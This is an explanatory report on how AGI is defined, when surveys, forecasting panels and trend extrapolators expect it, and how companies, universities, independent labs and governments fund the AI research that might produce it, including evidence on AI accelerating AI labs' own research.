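# AGI timelines and the institutions that might produce AGI

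## What AGI means and who might build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can do. There is no agreed test for it. Some researchers think AGI is already here, others expect it within a few years, and others think it requires a theory that nobody has yet. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, AGI has gone within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Most of those organisations are companies, and people disagree about whether AGI would arrive faster or more slowly if someone else were paying for the work.

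AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built to do one kind of task. A chess program, for example, cannot apply what it has learned to translation. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, a general system would be able to apply its skills to tasks it had not been trained to do. Today's chatbots are hard to classify. A single model can translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, so "narrow" hardly fits, but whether it counts as AGI depends on how general a system must be to qualify.

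When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason as people do. According to Voss and Jovanović's *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), the field then drifted towards solving one problem at a time, with programmers supplying much of the intelligence. By their account, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 as the title for a book meant to revive the original aim.

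In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credits Legg with the phrase. Goertzel thought "Real AI", the provisional title of the book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin, was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "AGI" earlier, in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes Gubrud's definition, which includes usefulness in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

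### Three working definitions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", its stand-in for AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey and gives the full definition. A second definition comes from a standing panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, whose latest answers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote a third definition into its charter in 2018.

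| | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work | Every task, physical ones included | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | "Most economically valuable work" |
| How well | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Better than humans |
| At what cost | Below that of human workers | At most five times that of equivalent human labour | No condition |
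| Other conditions | Works unaided; need only be feasible | On sale commercially | Highly autonomous |

Suppose a company sells an AI service that does 95% of the desk work in every office profession, better than nine professionals in ten, at twice the cost of a salaried employee. The service cannot control a robot, but it meets the panel's definition. It fails the AI Impacts definition because it costs more than a person and cannot wire a house. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on whether desk work makes up "most" economically valuable work, which the charter leaves open. If the company took the service off the market and kept it for its own use, the system would no longer meet the panel's definition, even though its abilities had not changed.

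Definitions have also changed while the term stayed the same. An earlier survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used the same term in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* but required the machine to do every task. They warned that surveys using the easier definition should be expected to yield earlier dates.

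Forecasts can differ even between survey questions that look equivalent. In the latest AI Impacts survey, sent out in December 2024, researchers placed the automation of every occupation 56 years later than machines that outperform humans at every task, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it.

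AGI already exists under a loose enough definition. In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed. The poll is small, and the figure is mainly a reminder that no one can say when AGI will arrive without first defining it.

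### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full timeline gives, for each year *t*, the probability *F*(*t*) that AGI will exist by then. This probability never falls as *t* increases, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive. The median is the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a personal forecast of a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Half of the probability falls outside the eighteen years between 2027 and 2045, a quarter on each side, so quoting only 2034 would wrongly suggest a prediction about the mid-2030s. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range rather than only a median for much the same reason.

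To produce a survey forecast, Grace and colleagues collect three points from each respondent (such as a 10% chance by one year, then 50% and 90% by two later ones), fit a smooth curve through them, and average the curves of all respondents. The published median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which can be a year that few respondents would have named.

A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met, and losing the condition changes the number. The panel's work shows how. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for dates on the assumption that this happens, and the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Dropping the assumption means multiplying:

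P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the same answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of separate answers does not give an exact result. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put the date several years too early.

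AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption", such as a world war. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasters ask how a timeline changes under different investment scenarios, because a bare probability doesn't show a decision-maker what a decision would change. But investors spend more when AGI already looks close, so a world with lavish funding may also have early AGI even if the funding did little. To isolate the effect of the money, a forecaster has to hold the state of knowledge fixed and change only the budget.

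### People, computing power and ideas

AI research has three main inputs: people, computing power and ideas. The people are researchers and engineers. Computing power, or compute, is the processing used to train and run AI models and to test research ideas. Ideas are the methods themselves, and when a better method reaches the same performance with less compute, researchers call it algorithmic progress. The inputs depend on one another, since people produce ideas and need compute to find out which ones work. They may also partly substitute for one another. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, would turn compute into something like extra staff. How far that substitution could go is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten calls this one of the biggest unknowns in its own forecast, because nobody knows how progress behaves once there is far more talent than compute for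 it to use.

The question of which input is scarcest is as old as the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the 1955 proposal in which McCarthy and his colleagues named the field. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

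The current wave of AI is based on large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in a vast body of text, and a computer adjusts the values after each error to make later predictions slightly better. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers they can check. Scaling means training a larger model with more data and computing power, using broadly the same methods. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in computing power has cut prediction error by a fairly steady proportion, which is why companies have been willing to pay for much larger models before knowing what they will do. But prediction error does not directly measure useful ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*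 notes that particular skills can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily, as when models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

### Four settings

All of these inputs cost money, and whoever provides it sets conditions. Four kinds of institution could plausibly build AGI.

University laboratories get most of their money from government research agencies and charities, in grants that commonly last three to five years. The funders want published findings and trained researchers, and other academics judge the results by deciding which papers to accept and cite. A professor with a permanent post can pursue an unfashionable idea for decades, but the doctoral students who do much of the work need publications within a few years to get a job. Universities have many researchers relative to their computing power. In the 2016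 survey by Grace and colleagues, 82% of the respondents worked in academia, though the sample consisted of authors at two research conferences, where academics publish.

A large company pays for AI research from the profits of its other products or with capital from shareholders and lenders. Its funders expect revenue eventually, or at least a position that rivals cannot take. Companies judge whether the work is succeeding by users, sales and scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Voss and Jovanović, more critically, add impressive demonstrations. A rich company can fund a loss-making project for many years if its leaders believe in it, but those leaders can also end it suddenly. Companies still release models quickly. Sarma and colleagues count four leading developers that released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025. Two of the four, OpenAI and Anthropic,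 began as independent laboratories but now sell enough products to belong in this group.

An independent laboratory is a research body outside both universities and large companies. Some are funded by donations, like FutureHouse, a non-profit founded in 2023 to build an AI scientist. Others are funded by investors who do not yet require a product, and the press calls those founded since about 2024 neolabs. Donors want progress on the laboratory's mission, while investors want a very large return later. Because the laboratory has no customers or journal referees to satisfy, it mainly has to meet its own milestones and keep its backers' confidence in the founders. It can go without results for as long as its cash and that confidence last, which may be only a few years.

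OpenAI's early history shows how those terms can change. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". In 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, announced a new legal structure that would let it raise more capital. The new investors could profit only up to a cap, which OpenAI described in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written before it restructured again in 2025.

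Governments pay for public projects and, unlike with university grants, also direct the work. They expect security, prestige or a service open to their citizens, and do not need a financial return. Officials and legislators judge the project against goals set at the start. Large public projects can take a decade or more to produce results, as particle accelerators and space programmes have, but they must survive annual budgets and changes of government.

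In practice, these four settings overlap. Companies sponsor professors, governments rent computing power from companies, and researchers move between all four. Forecasters seldom say which setting they have in mind. When Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, they told respondents to call a task feasible once "one of the best resourced labs" could manage it within a year. They did not ask what would happen without such a lab.

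The two remaining questions are when AGI will arrive, under a definition stated in advance, and how much, if at all, that date would change if a different kind of institution funded and directed the work.

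## When forecasters expect AGI

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the end of the century. Surveyed AI researchers and panels of forecasters mostly expect AGI in the 2040s or 2050s, while people who extrapolate recent trends expect AI to take over AI research within about two years. Some of the gap exists because forecasters define AGI differently. The rest comes from disagreement about whether recent progress will continue and how well test results carry over to ordinary work.

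### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the combined result as a 50% chance that, by 2042, machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

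In 2016, researchers answering the same question gave a date of 2061. The date was still around 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. Researchers thought the milestone was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 reflect a change of opinion in the field, most of it between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

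The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate every model released in 2026. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, who see models before anyone else does, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The respondents also put the automation of every occupation much later, at 2098. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours reviews AGI forecasts and suggests two explanations for the similar gap in the 2023 round. Respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines outperform them at everything, or they may not have thought hard about the question. The review adds that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, which is poor training for judging trends across a whole field. It concludes that many researchers consider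 AGI a realistic near-term possibility, but it puts little weight on the exact years.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is newer and far smaller. Playtech.ro reports that 24.3% of respondents expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together with the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, they make up about two-thirds of the sample. Yet 52.4% of all respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. Those answers are compatible if the respondent expects the breakthrough within five years, but contradictory if the respondent thinks AGI already exists.

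### Panels of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts and the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Removing that assumption means multiplying their estimates by 0.80, which gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in 2057 or 2058.

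This shortcut can give the wrong figure when panellists' answers differ. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second answers 80% and 20%, and the third 90% and 60%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 54%, with a median of 25%. With other answers, the shortcut could give a figure that is too low. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each member's two answers before taking the median.

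A median also doesn't show how far the panel's members disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Extrapolating trends

Trend forecasters pick something they can measure and work out when it will reach a level that matters. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds a given share of the time. The technology writer Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80% success was a few seconds in early 2020. In May 2026, METR put it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's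 Mythos model.

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. If that pace continued, a working month of about 167 hours would be between five and six doublings away, and AI systems would complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time around the middle of 2028.

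The extrapolation to month-long tasks covers only software, and it doesn't show what task length would count as AGI. The group tried to connect task length to AGI through a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster, and small differences on that point produce very different dates.

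The group's preferred replacement is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one. If engineers currently work 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5, and two doublings would raise it to 2, an uplift of 3. They extend the curve until it reaches the uplift they would expect from an automated coder.

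AI Futures Project also gives some weight to revenue. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the present size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group concedes that revenue growth changes often, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered an older approach, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need and then predicts when developers will have that much.

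In November 2026 the group brought its dates forward sharply. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to:

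1 + 0.80 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use the same figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They stress that it means much more than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive. AI research also depends on computing power, so faster staff would normally speed up the research as a whole by a smaller factor.

From there, they forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". This is defined like the automated coder but covers research as a whole, so a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extrapolating the recent pace without further acceleration puts this milestone before the end of 2027. Extrapolating the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The date is later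 if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

All the authors now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several of their methods give similar results, but most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. They also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

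The blogger thezvi also takes the new evidence seriously but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Statements by company leaders

Company leaders rarely give forecasts precise enough to check. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg column. The hint came without a definition of AGI, so it will be hard to check later. OpenAI also aims to have an AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028. Leaders know about models that outsiders have not seen, but they also need to impress investors.

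The table gathers the main forecasts. The forecasters collected their answers at different times and were not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | When made | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | Researchers in the same survey |
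| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as the panel defines it, assuming it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | April–May 2026 | Expert panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as the panel defines it, assuming it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2047 | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters |
| Cybernews poll, via Playtech.ro | AI at least equal to a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years | October 2026 | 103 researchers |
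| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | The authors |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | The authors |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | One blogger |

### Why the dates differ

A superhuman AI researcher would not need to be able to treat patients, argue in court or wire a house, so it could arrive years before a system that meets the AI Impacts definition, and both forecasts could be right. The forecasting website Metaculus ties its main AGI question to a fixed list of tests, including a long Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) and the assembly of a model car. A system that automated most office work might still be unable to assemble the car.

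The timing of the surveys accounts for more of the gap. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic, and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered almost two years before. Both groups may give earlier dates for AGI in their next surveys.

But the groups also differ in how much they trust a trend to continue. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's May figure is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At the rate the AI Futures Project measured, AI systems would reach eight hours around the end of 2026. Most experts therefore expected the trend to slow considerably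 almost at once.

Panellists also revise their forecasts slowly. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked them to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale of up to ten. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue that AI will speed up its own development. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to them. Better systems will do more of that work, so the next improvement should come sooner. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop this process. The scarcest remaining human contribution is what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's filtered model, AI systems already had the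 taste of an average researcher by September 2026. If that is right, and if their taste keeps improving, people would have little left to do in AI research. The resulting systems could then be improved until they could do the work of other professions too.

Each step is uncertain. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. That would matter, but it would hardly justify moving a forecast by several years.

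The best evidence for longer timelines also comes from inside the companies. Naam compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than real ones. METR had already recognised a gap of up to tenfold between the time a generally skilled programmer needs for a task and the time an expert in that area needs.

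If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the forecasts by less than two years, because 33 is about five doublings at the measured rate. A gap that keeps widening would be a bigger problem, because adding a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast would not correct for it. Naam found that the gap did widen between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. But four months is a short period, and staff may give the systems harder problems as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

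Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster scaling of training runs was not the cause. Both findings could be true, since the extra money could have gone into staff and experiments. If they are, AI would account for less of the acceleration.

Some of this disagreement may not be resolvable in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in particular abilities are. With little warning, a system could acquire a skill that a forecaster had expected to be a bottleneck, or it could remain poor at that skill long after its average performance had passed human level.

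### How past forecasts have fared

The oldest survey of AI timelines only partly supports the field's reputation for wildly optimistic predictions. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a computing system would show "intelligence at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys, fewer than a third expected this by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median estimate was 50 years. That was too early by the stricter definitions in use today, but respondents in recent surveys have generally expected a shorter wait.

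Individual predictions have a poorer record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions. They found that experts disagreed widely, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. AI Impacts' 18 years falls within that range, which is a reason for caution. But earlier rounds of the survey gave longer intervals, so the respondents have not simply repeated the same number.

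Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. At two conferences for people interested in AGI, in 2009 and 2012, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2040. Among members of a Greek association for AI, surveyed in 2013, it was 2050. AI Impacts suggests two explanations for AGI researchers' optimism: people who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But those researchers also know the most about the problem.

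The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, rather than asking them for predictions. Most said 10% or less, which at a constant rate would imply about 200 years for the whole distance. AI Impacts included similar questions in its 2016 survey, and a first look at the answers did not suggest such long timelines.

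Apart from Michie's, none of the surveys' dates for a 50% chance has passed, so nobody can score those forecasts properly yet. Shorter-range predictions are easier to check, and recently panels have underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments as well as predictions, as Hadshar describes. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The institute reported that the superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. An unlikely event does not by itself prove a forecaster wrong, and 172 groups of forecasts will include some misses.

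A second case came in 2026, when the institute asked its panel to forecast METR's 80% horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened by May.

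Specialists were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred in November.

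The same group had earlier erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July. By November, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, even though the other measures had lagged. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything had moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026. His separate median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision.

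These misses suggest that panels underestimate short-term gains on benchmarks and that trend forecasters overreact to the latest measurements. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a panel could be too pessimistic about every benchmark and still be right about 2050 if benchmark scores are a poor predictor of performance at work.

### What the forecasts assume about institutions

Almost all these forecasts assume that a few companies will keep spending heavily on models and computing power. The revenue method does so explicitly, since it works only if AI companies' sales keep growing each year. METR's time horizons measure what those companies' models can do, and extrapolating from them assumes that the spending trend will continue too, unless the forecaster adjusts for a change. Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project do adjust for slower growth in training compute and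 research staff, which they expect if AI's effect on its own development is left aside. Even so, the group defines its milestones by whether an AI company would rather lose its human staff or its AI systems, and its latest revision rests largely on evidence from one company.

Surveys and panels do not specify what kind of institution would build AGI or how it would be funded, so each respondent can imagine a different funder and budget. The Forecasting Research Institute requires that AGI be on sale, which would exclude a system that a government laboratory built for its own use.

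Lifland and colleagues specify only one change, a deliberate slowdown. By November 2026 that was a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. How far a slowdown would postpone the dates depends on its length and on who takes part. Forecasters have seldom asked how more money, or money from a different source, would affect the dates, although a small survey at the 2009 AGI conference did ask about extra funding.

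The dispute over what explains Anthropic's acceleration matters to that question. If it is mostly spending and staff, the date of AGI depends heavily on budgets, and a poorer institution would build it later. If it is mostly AI systems, the institutions with the best models for research have the advantage, and at present those are the companies.

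## The view that large companies will build it by scaling

Leaders of the biggest AI companies expect to reach AGI by extending what they already do. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful systems within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, quotes all three in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He thinks they are probably too optimistic but explains why they might be right.

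Proponents of this view argue that more computing power improves models at a fairly predictable rate, and that only very rich companies can buy enough of it. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next generation, and the models have started to do some of the research. If this cycle continues, they argue, building AGI will require no new theory or new kind of institution.

### How revenue pays for better models

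In 2025 Todd estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year. Better methods also made each unit of computing power about three times as effective every year, so the combined increase was twelvefold a year. Between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4 in 2023, the combined increase was about 300,000-fold. Todd expected an equally large increase by around 2028. Researchers dispute how much of the improvement came from computing power alone, but companies could plan around the combined trend.

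Companies have also found new ways to use computing power to make models more capable. In 2024, when chatbots seemed to be improving more slowly, developers began to succeed in training them further on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of its R1 model. Todd inferred that richer companies could spend a thousand times as much. Companies can also let a finished model work longer on each problem.

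Few organizations other than large companies can afford this scaling. Amodei projected that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion to train. Todd estimated that the cluster of chips for such a run would cost about ten times as much as the run. Google, Microsoft and Meta could consider spending this much because they were earning $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit.

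Day-to-day research has become expensive as well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. One in ten used more than $7,000. Over a year of 230 working days, those sums come to about $138,000 and $1.6 million per person. OpenAI presumably pays less than this to run its own models. A university would have to pay the full price out of its grants, and it could not buy unreleased models.

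The companies recover the money through sales. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described the cycle in round figures. If revenue rises fivefold, a company can spend five times as much on chips. Chips have historically doubled in efficiency about every two years, so computing power rises roughly tenfold. Recently, ten times the computing power has brought in about ten times the revenue, which the company can spend on still more chips. The tenfold figure includes two years of chip improvement. If the fivefold rise in revenue takes only one year, chips improve by a factor of about 1.4, and computing power grows sevenfold. The cycle would still speed up as long as sales grew in proportion to computing power.

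Sales have been growing faster each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of the leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. In the first quarter of 2026 it roughly tripled from a base of about $10 billion a year, which is an annual growth rate of 80-fold. Todd warns that Anthropic accounts for the apparent acceleration, and that its growth may fall back to the industry's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The industry's total revenue matters more to the scaling argument than any one company's, because a company that takes customers from a rival doesn't increase the total amount the two can spend.

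Products may also supply training data. When an AI agent (a system that works through a long task using software tools) succeeds at a job, its developers can train the next model on the record of its steps. A company whose agents do paid work has many realistic jobs to learn from, if its customers allow it.

### AI in the companies' own research

In autumn 2025, as The Information reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of having AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions, according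 to Fortune (2026). OpenAI chose the first target, defined it and measured the result itself, so its success is only weak evidence that it will meet the second.

Anthropic followed eleven days later with its R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to fully autonomous AI (level 5). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The table lists the companies' results alongside what Anthropic's employees told METR about their own productivity.

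| Measure | Result | Who measured it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, via Mint | Rated internal work records, including Slack messages |
| Share at level 3 or above | Over 90% in August 2026 | Anthropic, via Mint | Same records |
| Agents' working time per day of human work | 3.1 days in mid-August 2026, under 1 before June | OpenAI | Compared agents' running time with staff time, in eight-hour days |
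| Successful tasks of 4–8 hours in which people had to intervene | Over half, in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI | An AI classifier judged records of researchers' sessions |
| Employees' productivity with AI | About 12 times that without it, autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, via The Indian Express | Informal Slack polls and interviews |

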